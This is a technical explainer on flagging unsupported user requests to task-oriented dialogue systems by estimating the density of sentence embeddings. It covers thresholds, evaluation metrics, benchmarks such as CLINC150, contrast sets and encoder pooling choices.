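# Detecting unfamiliar requests to a dialogue system by estimating the density of sentence embeddings

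## What the detector does in a dialogue system

A task-oriented dialogue system does a limited set of jobs in response to requests in ordinary language. A bank's assistant, for example, reports balances and moves money. Developers call each job an intent. Users rarely know the full list of intents, and eventually they ask for something that is not on it. Density-based detection is one way to catch such requests before the system acts on them. The detector turns each sentence into a list of numbers and flags any sentence whose numbers are far from those of ordinary requests.

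Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, illustrate the problem with a personal-finance assistant. A user asks for a balance and gets it. The user then asks for something the assistant has no function for, but the software matches the request to one of its intents anyway and gives an unrelated reply. In a third exchange, the software identifies the request as out of scope, meaning that the system does not support it, and gives a fallback reply. An irrelevant reply does little harm, but intents also trigger actions, and some unsupported requests are similar to supported ones. For example, the researchers' dataset includes "create a contact labeled mom" as an unsupported request and sending a text to mom as a supported one. An assistant that confuses the two may send an unwanted text.

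*Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, includes bank customers' complaints about the milder failure. One cardholder with a payment due that day reported going in circles with a virtual assistant and expecting a late fee. Another person was disputing a debt to a company where they had no account, and the chat kept telling them to log in. The bureau calls these "doom loops" and says they often start when a problem falls outside what the chatbot can do. Such complaints are weak evidence of how common the failure is.

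The company may also have to pay for what its software says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ordered the airline to pay a passenger C$650.88 in damages because its chatbot had wrongly said that customers could claim a bereavement fare after booking. A detector of unfamiliar requests might well not have helped, because bereavement fares are an ordinary subject for an airline and the error was in the chatbot's answer.

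### Why a classifier answers anyway

Most such systems pick the intent with a classifier, a model that developers train on example sentences labelled with the right intent. Larson and colleagues' data has 150 intents and 100 training sentences for each. This kind of training assumes that every sentence the system will ever meet comes from the same source as the training data, and so belongs to one of the known intents. This is called the closed-world assumption. Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* that it often fails in deployment. If a user asks about last night's football, a classifier with 150 intent labels and no label for "none of these" will still assign one of the 150.

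An obvious remedy is to check how confident the classifier is. For each intent k it computes a raw score z_k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into shares that add up to one:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The maximum softmax probability is the probability the classifier assigns to its most likely intent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed a simple test that treats an input as unfamiliar if this probability is low.

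The weakness is that softmax confidence depends only on the differences between logits. With three intents, logits of 4, 0 and 0 give the first one 96%. Logits of −6, −10 and −10 also give it 96%, although all three are lower by ten. A sentence that fits every intent badly can therefore still get high confidence for the one it fits least badly. The exponential makes this worse by turning a modest gap between logits into a large gap between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

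Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a stronger result for networks made of ReLU units, a common building block that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Under a mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by an ever larger number drives the network's confidence in some class toward 100%. This happens because the network behaves as a single linear function once the input is far enough out, so the gaps between logits keep growing with distance. The proof needs inputs that can grow without limit, but sentence vectors generally stay within a bounded range. The theorem therefore explains a tendency toward high confidence but doesn't give an error rate for a banking assistant.

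In dialogue, the more common cause of a classifier's misplaced confidence is probably wording that unsupported requests share with supported ones. Zheng, Chen and Huang (2019), in *Out-of-domain Detection for Natural Language Understanding in Dialog Systems*, give the example of a phone with no Bluetooth module whose owner says "Turn on the Bluetooth please". The phone supports many requests of the form "turn on … please", so the classifier may well be confident about this one.

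The maximum softmax probability is still useful, because a detector needs only the ranking to be right. The digit classifier gave the noise a score of 91%, but it scored a real digit higher than the noise about 90% of the time. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) tested the same score on Larson and colleagues' data. With a good modern classifier, it ranked a random unsupported request as more abnormal than a random supported one 97.1% of the time. A score based on distance from the training data did better by little more than one percentage point, but that is a fair share of the 2.9% of comparisons that the softmax score got wrong.

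Softmax gives p(y | x), the probability of each intent y assuming one of them is right, while a density model estimates p(x), how common inputs like x are. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with showing that p(y | x) is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs even without a model of p(x). The argument for density is that it measures unfamiliarity directly, whereas softmax confidence reflects it only indirectly.

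### Sentences as points

Estimating a density requires numerical data, so a neural network called the encoder converts each sentence into a vector, the sentence embedding. The vector has a fixed length, typically several hundred numbers, however long the sentence is. These numbers are like coordinates on a map with several hundred dimensions instead of two.

Positions on this map reflect meaning because of how the network learned them. In *Neural sentence embedding using only in-domain sentences for out-of-domain sentence detection*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on Korean Wikipedia to predict the words around a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so "London" should be closer to "Paris" than to "apple". A second network, the encoder, then processes the word vectors in order and combines them into one vector for the sentence.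 If the encoder is good, "what's in my savings account" and "how much money do I have" are close together even though they share no words.

A probability density describes where points are crowded. Like a very fine histogram, it is high where examples are common and low where they are rare, and the total volume under it is one. Adding up the density over a region gives a probability, but the density at a single point is not a probability and can exceed one.

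Suppose the embedding were a single number and supported requests followed a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The density would be about 0.40 at 0 and about 0.00013 at 4. Practitioners work with logarithms because densities over hundreds of numbers can become too large or too small for a computer to represent. Here the natural logarithms are about −0.9 and −8.9. A cut-off at −4 would flag every sentence more than about 2.5 units from the centre, including about 1.3% of supported requests.

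### The four steps

When a request x arrives, the detector works as follows.

1. The encoder E turns the sentence into a vector, E(x).
2. The density model p, which developers have fitted beforehand to the vectors of supported requests, gives that vector a score, log p(E(x)).
3. The detector compares the score with a threshold τ.
4. If the score is below the threshold, the system falls back: it holds off from acting and does something safer. Otherwise the request goes on to the intent classifier as usual.

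The decision rule fits on one line:

flag x if log p(E(x)) < τ

Many papers reverse the sign, so a higher score means a less familiar request. For instance, Podolskiy and colleagues reject a request when d(x) ≥ θ. Setting d(x) = −log p(E(x)) and θ = −τ gives the same rule, except when d(x) = θ.

The rule's results depend on the encoder, which determines where the points lie, and on the density model, which determines the contours around them. The choice of threshold trades missed unfamiliar requests against false alarms. The rule contains no list of the system's functions. It measures whether a request is unusual, which is evidence about whether the system supports it, but the system may support an unusual request or fail to support an ordinary one.

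### Learning without examples of what to reject

The density model in step 2 is trained only on supported requests, an approach called one-class detection. The supervised alternative is to collect unsupported requests as well and train a classifier to tell the two apart. Larson and colleagues tried two versions of this. One added a 151st intent, meaning "out of scope", to the 150 supported intents, and the other ran a separate yes-or-no classifier before the 150-intent classifier.

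Training on unsupported sentences helps when there are enough of them. With 100 in the training set, a classifier built on BERT, a language encoder from Google, caught 40.3% of the unsupported test requests by assigning them to the 151st intent. With 250, it caught 59.2%. A threshold on the same model's confidence caught 52.3% with no unsupported sentences in training. These figures are from 2019, and later encoders do much better.

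Collecting examples of unsupported requests is the hard part. Larson and colleagues paid crowd workers to write them, but only about 69% of the results were unsupported, and sorting them required people who knew all 150 intents well. Substitutes that are easier to get are unreliable. When the researchers added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to their 250 examples, three of the five classifiers they compared caught more unsupported requests than they had with a reduced set of supported sentences, but the two that had caught the most, including BERT, caught fewer.

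Negative examples also introduce bias, because they cover only part of what people might say outside the bounded set of supported requests. If a team writes its negative examples about sport, small talk and the stock market, the classifier becomes good at rejecting those topics but not necessarily others. Zheng and colleagues likewise describe the space of unsupported input as too broad for a limited sample to capture. The examples also become outdated. Ryu and colleagues observe that whenever developers extend the system, they have to review the old negative examples because the system now supports some of those requests. With a one-class detector, they add sentences for the new function and fit the density again.

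Despite this convenience, the one-class approach has trouble with near misses, which are unsupported requests that closely resemble supported ones, because the supported data doesn't show where they begin. Podolskiy and colleagues' distance-based detector accepted requests to read a friend's text message because the system had an intent for sending texts. A few labelled counterexamples might have taught a supervised classifier the difference. The term "one-class" can also be misleading, because a density fitted without unsupported requests still needs a threshold, and developers often choose one using a small validation set that includes unsupported requests.

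Training on supported sentences alone predates neural encoders, but early detectors represented a sentence by its word counts and handled unseen words poorly. In 2018, Ryu and colleagues replaced the counts with a learned sentence vector. Their detector compressed and reconstructed the vector, then flagged sentences with high reconstruction error, which it treated as a sign of low density. At the threshold where it wrongly accepted unsupported sentences and wrongly rejected supported ones at the same rate, that rate was 7.0%, against 11.0% for the best method that used word counts. Encoders pre-trained on huge amounts of general text later became dominant, and in 2023 Lang and colleagues called models such as BERT the de facto standard. In *DROID* (2025), Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues described a compact detector that combines a general encoder with one adapted to the system's own domain.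 They trained only 1.5 million parameters and reported gains over other recent methods, with the largest gains where training data was scarce.

### After the flag

When the detector flags a request, the system holds off, but the flag alone doesn't determine the right reply, which depends on why the request looked strange.

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) distinguishes two cases for assistants that use language models to call external tools. If a suitable tool exists but the user has left out a detail it needs, the assistant should ask a follow-up question. If no tool is suitable, it should say that it cannot help. Models from 2024 often did neither. Llama 3.1 70B, a large open model from Meta, chose to call a made-up tool in 57% of test questions that came with no tools. Training on examples of the right behaviour reduced this figure from 19% to 1.2% for one much smaller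 model. A density score cannot distinguish the two cases by itself, because a request such as "transfer some money" is familiar but still requires a follow-up question.

The system can also search the company's help pages, which helps users who want information but not those who want something done. One of the CFPB's complainants had already read the FAQ page, and the chatbot kept returning the same answers from it. Another option is to pass the request to a second model. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes an intent classifier that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day and passes only its uncertain cases to a fine-tuned language model, which makes the final decision. A density score could replace the classifier's uncertainty as the trigger, and the language model would still run on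 only a fraction of the traffic.

The last step is to hand the customer to a person, which California law will soon partly govern. AB 1609, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, will require large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer with a human within 15 minutes of a request, or else schedule an appointment, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for businesses with more than $500 million in revenue, with fines of up to $5,000 per violation, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The 15 minutes start when the customer asks for a person, whether or not a detector has flagged anything.

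The choice of fallback affects where the threshold should be set. Larson and colleagues considered missing an unfamiliar request worse than raising a false alarm, because a wrongly flagged user only has to rephrase or learns what the system can do. That holds when the fallback is a polite message, but a false alarm does much more harm when the user has to wait fifteen minutes for an agent or is sent back to the FAQ page.

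## Thresholds, held-out tests and measures of success

The density model gives every request a score, and developers must choose a threshold τ below which the system rejects a request. They can set τ using supported requests alone, or also use examples of requests the system should reject.

### Choosing a threshold from supported requests

The simpler method needs a batch of supported requests that weren't used to fit the density. The developers score these requests and set τ just above the lowest 5% of scores. With 1,000 requests, the detector then flags 50. They can't reuse the training requests, because a density model usually fits its training points too closely. A threshold that rejects 5% of those would reject more than 5% of new supported requests.

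*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) points out that in-distribution (ID) data is enough to set a tolerable false alarm rate. Balancing false alarms against misses also requires out-of-distribution (OOD) data. If a team sets the threshold to accept 95% of supported requests, it can expect the detector to wrongly reject about 5% of them, but it can't tell whether the detector will catch 90% of unsupported requests or only 10%.

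Even the 5% is an estimate, since another sample of 1,000 requests would give a slightly different threshold. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes a bound on this error that applies to any score, including a density. If developers aim for a false alarm rate q and calibrate on m independent requests, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true rate is no higher than

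q + √( ln(2/δ) / 2m )

For m = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the second term is 4.3 percentage points, so an intended false alarm rate of 5% could be as high as 9.3%. With 10,000 requests, the upper limit falls to 6.4%. These are worst cases, and the typical sampling error with 1,000 requests is only about 0.7 points. Developers who need a firm limit can follow *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) and set a more cautious threshold that keeps the false alarm rate under the target with a probability they choose.

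None of this helps if the supported requests change. In the experiments in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a detector calibrated on training data raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended, which would turn an intended rate of 5% into 9.7%. The cause was a change in the spread of the in-distribution data between training and test, and correcting for a shift in its average did not reduce the excess. A bank could recalibrate on last month's traffic, but someone would first have to remove the unsupported requests.

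### Choosing a threshold with examples to reject

The alternative is to try many thresholds on a development set that contains both kinds of request and keep the one with the best result. Larson and colleagues did this for their confidence-based detectors, counting "out of scope" as one more intent when they computed the validation score. Gangal, Arora and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection*, likewise used validation data to find the threshold with the best macro-F1, a measure defined below.

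A detector tuned this way is no longer strictly one-class, because its threshold is learned from examples of what to reject. The supervision is mild, since learning one number takes far fewer examples than training a classifier. But the threshold still depends on which OOD examples the team had and on their share of the development set.

Results on image data show how much the choice of examples can matter. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) tested a detector for a classifier of everyday objects, with the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar images. The detector missed 4.3% of the images in one unfamiliar collection, 11.4% in another, and 50.9% in a collection of photographed house numbers. When the threshold was set using a separate collection of unfamiliar images, the misses on house numbers fell to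 17.0%, but false alarms rose to 19.6%.

Benchmarks often hide this problem by using a new threshold for each OOD test set. A deployed system must use one threshold for whatever users type. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues therefore recommend a single threshold for all the test sets, based either on ID data or on OOD data not used in the final test.

### AUROC, AUPR and F1

Most papers postpone choosing a threshold and report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD requests caught against the share of ID requests wrongly flagged at each possible threshold. The area equals the probability that a random OOD request gets a higher abnormality score than a random ID request, so a detector that guesses at random gets 50%. Suppose three ID requests have abnormality scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD requests have scores of 3 and 5. The OOD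 request has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 83%.

AUROC depends only on ranking, so it doesn't measure how precisely the threshold must be set. Two detectors can both reach 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between ID and OOD scores and the other a narrow one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed a measure that averages both error rates over all thresholds, so it improves as the gap widens. However, it requires scores between 0 and 1, and rescaling them changes the result. This makes it awkward for log densities, which have no fixed range.

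AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. If OOD is the positive class, recall is the share of OOD requests that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged requests that are OOD. AUPR is sensitive to class imbalance, although Gangal and colleagues wrongly describe it as insensitive. A detector that guesses has an AUPR about equal to the positive class's share of the data, so the same detector can look very good or mediocre depending on which class is positive. In Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, the best detector on Larson and colleagues' data had an AUPR of 95.4% with ID as positive and 59.9% with OOD as positive. Guessing would have scored about 82% and 18%.

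F1 needs a threshold. It combines precision P and recall R into one number that is high only when both are:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all classes. If there are 150 intents and one class for unknown requests, that one class makes up less than 1% of the average. Many papers therefore report separate scores for known and unknown intents. Rashwan and colleagues, for example, reported 93.65% for known and 95.88% for unknown intents on Larson and colleagues' data, averaged over tests in which 25%, 50% or 75% of the intents counted as known. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a detector that flags every request already has an F1 of 86% on unknown intents when only a quarter of equally common intents are known.

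### Two meanings of FPR@95

FPR@95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. Researchers disagree about which class is positive, so the two versions of the metric measure different errors.

- With OOD as positive, the threshold is where the detector catches 95% of OOD requests. FPR@95 is then the share of supported requests it flags by mistake, which is a rate of false alarms.
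- With ID as positive, the threshold is where the detector accepts 95% of supported requests. FPR@95 is then the share of OOD requests it lets through, which is a rate of misses.

The influential image paper *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and Lang and colleagues' survey of language research both treat ID as the positive class, while Gangal and colleagues treat OOD as positive. Recent papers still differ, with *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) treating ID as positive and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) treating anomalies as positive. Gangal and colleagues also describe their measure in words as the fraction of flagged points that are ID. That fraction is one minus the precision, and it is usually much larger than the measure itself.

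Podolskiy and colleagues reported both versions. The table gives their results on Larson and colleagues' data for three detectors. Two use a convolutional network, an older type of encoder, and the third uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The Mahalanobis score measures distance from the training data, taking the data's spread into account.

| Detector | False alarms when it catches 95% of OOD | Misses when it accepts 95% of ID |
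|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, softmax | 26.4% | 24.4% |
| Convolutional network, Mahalanobis | 16.4% | 27.8% |
| RoBERTa, Mahalanobis | 6.8% | 7.3% |

For the convolutional network, the Mahalanobis score is clearly better than softmax when judged by false alarms, but softmax is slightly better when judged by misses. A reader who compares FPR@95 values from two papers could easily pick the wrong detector if one value measures false alarms and the other measures misses.

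The version with ID as positive is also closer to what a developer can do, because setting its threshold requires only supported requests. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of OOD requests requires labelled OOD requests, which in published tests are usually those in the test set itself.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a false alarm rate that sounds low can produce more false alarms than true ones, because supported requests are usually far more common than OOD requests. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are OOD. If the detector flags 95% of the OOD requests and 20% of the supported ones, it raises 475 true alarms and 1,900 false alarms. Its precision is then 475 out of 2,375, or 20%.

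At the 6.8% false alarm rate that Podolskiy and colleagues measured for their best detector, there would be 646 false alarms and the precision would be 42%. More than half of the users who got the fallback would have asked for something the system can do. Reaching 90% precision at the same recall would require a false alarm rate below 0.6%.

In general, if a fraction π of requests are OOD, the detector catches a fraction r of them, and its false alarm rate is f, then

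precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Test sets tend to contain a larger share of OOD requests than the 5% in this example. The share is 18% in Larson and colleagues' test data, where catching 95% of OOD requests and wrongly flagging 6.8% of in-scope ones gives a precision of 76%. AUROC and FPR@95 would be the same in both settings, but precision, F1 and AUPR would fall as OOD requests became rarer. A developer therefore needs an estimate of π from real traffic to predict how the detector will affect customers.

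### The main test sets

Lang and colleagues distinguish three ways to make the OOD part of a test: people write the sentences, researchers withhold some intents from training, or researchers take sentences from another collection of text.

Larson and colleagues' dataset, usually called CLINC150, is the best-known example of the written kind. Its test set has 4,500 supported queries, 30 for each of the 150 intents, and 1,000 out-of-scope queries. Some of the out-of-scope queries came from crowd workers who tried to write a request for a given intent but produced something that matched none of the intents. Others came from prompts about topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere, with at most four queries per prompt. The researchers put all of a worker's supported queries into the same split, so that a detector couldn't score better by having seen that person's phrasing in training.

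ROSTD, from Gangal and colleagues, adds about 4,590 OOD sentences to an existing dataset with 12 intents in three areas, including alarms and weather. The people who wrote them saw examples of every intent and had to produce sensible English that fitted none of them. Two other people then checked each sentence, and a third settled disagreements. The sentences include subjective questions, such as "What color goes well with navy blue?", and requests for things the assistant can't do, such as "fix a pot of coffee".

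SNIPS has about 14,500 sentences in only seven intents and no OOD examples, so researchers withhold some of the intents and treat their sentences as OOD. This requires no new data and works with any labelled dataset, but the SNIPS test set has only 700 sentences, and results depend heavily on which intents are withheld. Podolskiy and colleagues' best detector had a false alarm rate of 12.3% at 95% recall, with a standard deviation of 10.3 points across runs. It did badly when one of two similar intents, such as searching for film showings and searching for creative works, was withheld and the other was kept.

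Xu and colleagues fitted a detector to film reviews and tested it against 500 sentences from each of four other sources, including newsgroup posts and image captions.

| Test | OOD part | Best AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Written by crowd workers | 98.4% | Podolskiy and colleagues |
| ROSTD | Written by annotators | 99.8% | Podolskiy and colleagues |
| SNIPS | Withheld intents | 97.6% | Podolskiy and colleagues |
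| Film reviews against other corpora | Borrowed | 99.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| CLINC150, without intent labels | Written by crowd workers | 84.4% | Xu and colleagues |

Unfamiliar examples are easier to detect when they are borrowed from a different dataset. Using the same method, Xu and colleagues scored 99.9% on film reviews and 84.4% on CLINC150. Film reviews and image captions differ in topic, vocabulary and style, so a detector can tell them apart without using any information about what a user wants. CLINC150's out-of-scope queries read like its supported ones and often share their topics.

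ROSTD has become easy too. In 2019, Gangal and colleagues found it a better test than SNIPS, because plain softmax confidence had an AUROC of only 71% on it while their best method reached 98%. Two years later, softmax with RoBERTa reached 99.3%. ROSTD is probably easy because the assistant covers so few areas that almost any other request is far from them.

Text borrowed from another dataset isn't always easy to detect, though. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. At thresholds that accepted 95% of data like the model's training data, confidence-based detectors also accepted more than 95% of the examples from SNLI, another dataset for the same task. Whether that is an error is debatable, since the possible answers are the same and the model may well get many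 of those examples right. Li and colleagues note that earlier critics had already objected that benchmarks mix changes in the source of the text with the arrival of new classes.

### Recent criticism and revision

Recent work suggests SNIPS is the weakest of the benchmarks. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, had 41 small open models classify requests given only a list of intents. On SNIPS, 32 of the models exceeded 80% accuracy, including some that did poorly on the other datasets, and the researchers recommend giving SNIPS less weight. They measured classification, not OOD detection, but if weak models can separate the seven intents without training on them, a withheld intent will often be easy to detect too.

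The same models did much worse on HINT3, three datasets from live shopping and gaming chatbots. On the hardest of these, from a fantasy cricket game, the best model was right 53.7% of the time. HINT3's test sets also contain many out-of-scope requests, which makes them useful for testing detectors. Zaera and colleagues used them alongside 6,492 real user utterances from their own system, which they labelled by hand with 42 intents. An advantage of tests like these is that the requests weren't written for a benchmark.

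CLINC150 is still widely used, but not always with its original split. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (2026) divides each of its datasets 6:1:3 into training, validation and test data. For CLINC150's 22,500 supported queries, that would mean 13,500 for training instead of 15,000, so the paper's scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Small differences between the highest-scoring detectors also mean little, because some of the remaining errors come from mislabelled test queries.

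### Contrast sets

Every test described so far uses a held-out set or something like it, and a held-out set has the same gaps as the data it came from. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) cites a dataset in which the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where one sentence follows from another. A model can raise its test score by exploiting that pattern without understanding either sentence, because the test data has the same pattern.

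Their remedy is the contrast set, which experts build by making small but meaningful edits to test examples that typically change the right answer. For a bank's assistant that can freeze a card but not unfreeze one, "freeze my card" might become "unfreeze my card". The edit keeps nearly all the original wording, so a detector can't rely on topic or style. The experts work without looking at a model's answers, because otherwise the set would mostly reflect that model's weaknesses. Contrast sets are nearly the opposite of adversarial examples, which are edits that change the model's answer while the right answer stays the same.

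Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets by editing test examples from ten language datasets, and models did worse on the edited examples in all ten. A BERT classifier of film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and a reading-comprehension model fell from 79.9 to 54.2. The reading-comprehension model got the original and every edited version right in 39% of sets, a measure called contrast consistency. People scored about the same on the film reviews before and after the edits (94.3% and 93.9%), so the edited examples weren't simply harder. For many of the datasets, one person could make 1,000 examples in about a week.

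If a model does poorly on a contrast set, its decision boundary is wrong near those examples. A good result is weaker evidence, because the set can't include every possible edit and the boundary may still be wrong elsewhere.

Writing the edits is also hard to automate. *Can Your Model Tell a Negation from an Implicature?* (2024) describes using GPT-4 to negate requests from CLINC150 and two similar datasets. When asked to do this directly, GPT-4 changed a question about whether an airline has restrictions on carry-on bags into one about whether it has no restrictions, which has the same intent. The researchers had to write negated intents by hand before having the model edit the requests to match.

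Small edits are an especially hard test for a density detector. If "freeze my card" and "unfreeze my card" have almost the same embedding, they also have almost the same density, and no threshold can reliably accept one and reject the other. AUROC on such pairs would be close to 50%, even for a detector that scores 98% on CLINC150. Contrast data for dialogue can also come from real users. For example, researchers tested a hotel-booking assistant on a set of Tripadvisor questions.

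## Turning a request into a vector, and whether to train the encoder

How well a detector can separate similar requests depends on the encoder. Most modern encoders are transformers, which produce a vector for each word or part of a word instead of one for the whole sentence, so developers have to decide how to combine them. They also have to decide whether to train the encoder on the system's own requests or use it unchanged. The decision about training has the larger effect on what the detector catches, and researchers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about it between 2021 and 2023.

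### From token vectors to one sentence vector

A transformer splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. A series of layers then updates each token's vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so "card" gets different vectors in "freeze my card" and "send a birthday card". The base version of RoBERTa has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector. A six-token request therefore produces 72 vectors, which must be reduced to one for the density model.

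A common shortcut is to use the last layer's vector for a special marker that the software puts before every sentence. The marker has no meaning of its own, so its vector can hold information about the whole sentence. When developers fine-tune the network as a classifier, it also predicts the intent from this vector.

Mean pooling averages the vectors of all the tokens instead. Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, went further and averaged over the layers as well. If h_ij is the vector of token j in layer i, with n tokens and L layers, the sentence vector is

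v = (1/L) Σ_i (1/n) Σ_j h_ij

They fine-tuned RoBERTa on four datasets and tested it on text from other tasks, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ID text. A Mahalanobis detector using the marker's vector missed 17.4% of the OOD text on average. Averaging over tokens alone reduced this to 14.8%, averaging over layers alone to 13.3%, and doing both to 3.1%.

Almost none of that gain carries over to unsupported requests in dialogue. Averaging raised AUROC from 69.9% to 97.6% with short film reviews as ID data and long film reviews as OOD data, but only from 97.6% to 97.9% on CLINC150. The averaged vectors keep more information about general features of the text, such as its length. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's length category from the averaged vector 91.3% of the time, against 48.6% from the marker's vector. Information about length helps a bank's assistant detect a long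 pasted email, but a request for an unsupported service is usually about as long as any other.

### Learning which tokens to count

Averaging a sentence's token vectors can also hide what is unusual about it. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with artificial sentences of two tokens, where each token has a vector of two numbers. Every ID sentence has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD sentence has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). All the averages are close to (0, 0), so a density model fitted to them cannot separate the two groups.

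Their method replaces the plain average with a weighted one. A learned vector w, called a query, determines the weight a_s of each token vector z_s:

a_s = exp(β w·z_s) / Σ_t exp(β w·z_t)

The larger β is, the more weight goes to tokens that point in the same direction as w. For example, when w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the token at (1, 1) in an ID sentence gets 98% of the weight, and the dot product of w with the weighted average is about 1.93. In an OOD sentence, both tokens get equal weight and the dot product is 0.

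The detector applies the same weighting to all the training tokens pooled together, which also gives about 1.93 here. It then squares the difference between the sentence's value and the pooled value, which gives about 0 for an ID sentence and 3.7 for an OOD one. A real detector sums these squared differences over many queries. If β is 0, every token has the same weight, as in mean pooling, and the sum can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance when there are as many queries as the vectors have dimensions.

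Hofmann and colleagues tested it on a model that summarises news articles. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ID articles, a Mahalanobis detector with mean pooling missed 39.7% of OOD documents on average, and theirs missed 4.7%. For a translation model, the miss rate fell only from 80.5% to 75.3%. They did not test requests to a dialogue system, where the benefit could well be smaller, since averaging loses less information from an eight-word request than from a news article. They also trained on 100,000 ID texts, while CLINC150 has 15,000 supported training queries.

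### One distance per layer

Choosing a single layer is difficult because the best one depends on the OOD data, which developers don't have in advance. Xu and colleagues gave the vectors from each layer of an untrained BERT to a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around ID data. The top layer was best at telling film reviews from other corpora, with an AUROC of 92.7%. The bottom layer was best on CLINC150, but reached only 64.6%. RoBERTa's top layer did little better than chance on CLINC150, at 53.4% with the marker's vector and 51.6% with mean pooling.

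Joining all 12 layers end to end would give 9,216 numbers per request. Measuring how those numbers vary together would take a matrix with about 85 million entries, far too many to estimate from 15,000 queries. Xu and colleagues instead reduced each layer to one number. For layer ℓ, they computed the mean c_ℓ and covariance matrix Σ_ℓ of the training vectors, then measured a new request's squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

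M_ℓ(x) = (f_ℓ(x) − c_ℓ)ᵀ Σ_ℓ⁻¹ (f_ℓ(x) − c_ℓ)

Here f_ℓ(x) is the request's vector in that layer. The 12 distances go to the one-class support vector machine, which learns how much weight to give each layer. This method needs no intent labels, but it ignores any correlation between layers.

With RoBERTa, the method reached an AUROC of 78.6% on CLINC150 and 99.8% on the cross-corpus test, against 64.6% and 92.7% for the best single layer of either model. The single-layer detectors received raw vectors instead of distances, so these gains didn't come only from using more layers. When the researchers replaced the 12 Mahalanobis distances with Euclidean ones, which ignore the data's spread, AUROC fell to 56.9% on CLINC150 but stayed at 99.5% on the cross-corpus test. On CLINC150, then, combining layers helped only when the distances accounted for spread.

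The new method caught a request for help with simple algebra. The single-layer detector had missed it, probably because many supported requests also begin with "can you tell me how to". Both detectors missed "what oil is best for chicken", which resembles supported requests for recipes. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) also found that combining layers improves detection, mainly in image models such as CLIP.

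An AUROC of 78.6% is still far below the 98.4% that Podolskiy and colleagues reached on the same dataset with a Mahalanobis detector. The main difference is that they fine-tuned their encoder on the 150 intent labels.

### When an untouched encoder is better

Whether fine-tuning helps depends on what makes a text unfamiliar. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes semantic shift from background shift. In a semantic shift, the text belongs to a class that was absent from training, as when a customer asks a bank's assistant to order a pizza. In a background shift, the classes stay the same but the style or source changes, as when a customer asks for their account balance in the style of a formal letter.

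They showed that background shift and semantic shift call for different detectors. To create a background shift, they added encyclopedia text to the ID film reviews and added online comments to the OOD reviews. The longer these additions were, the better a detector based on a language model's density did. To create a semantic shift, they moved news categories from ID to OOD. As they moved more categories, a detector based on a classifier's confidence improved.

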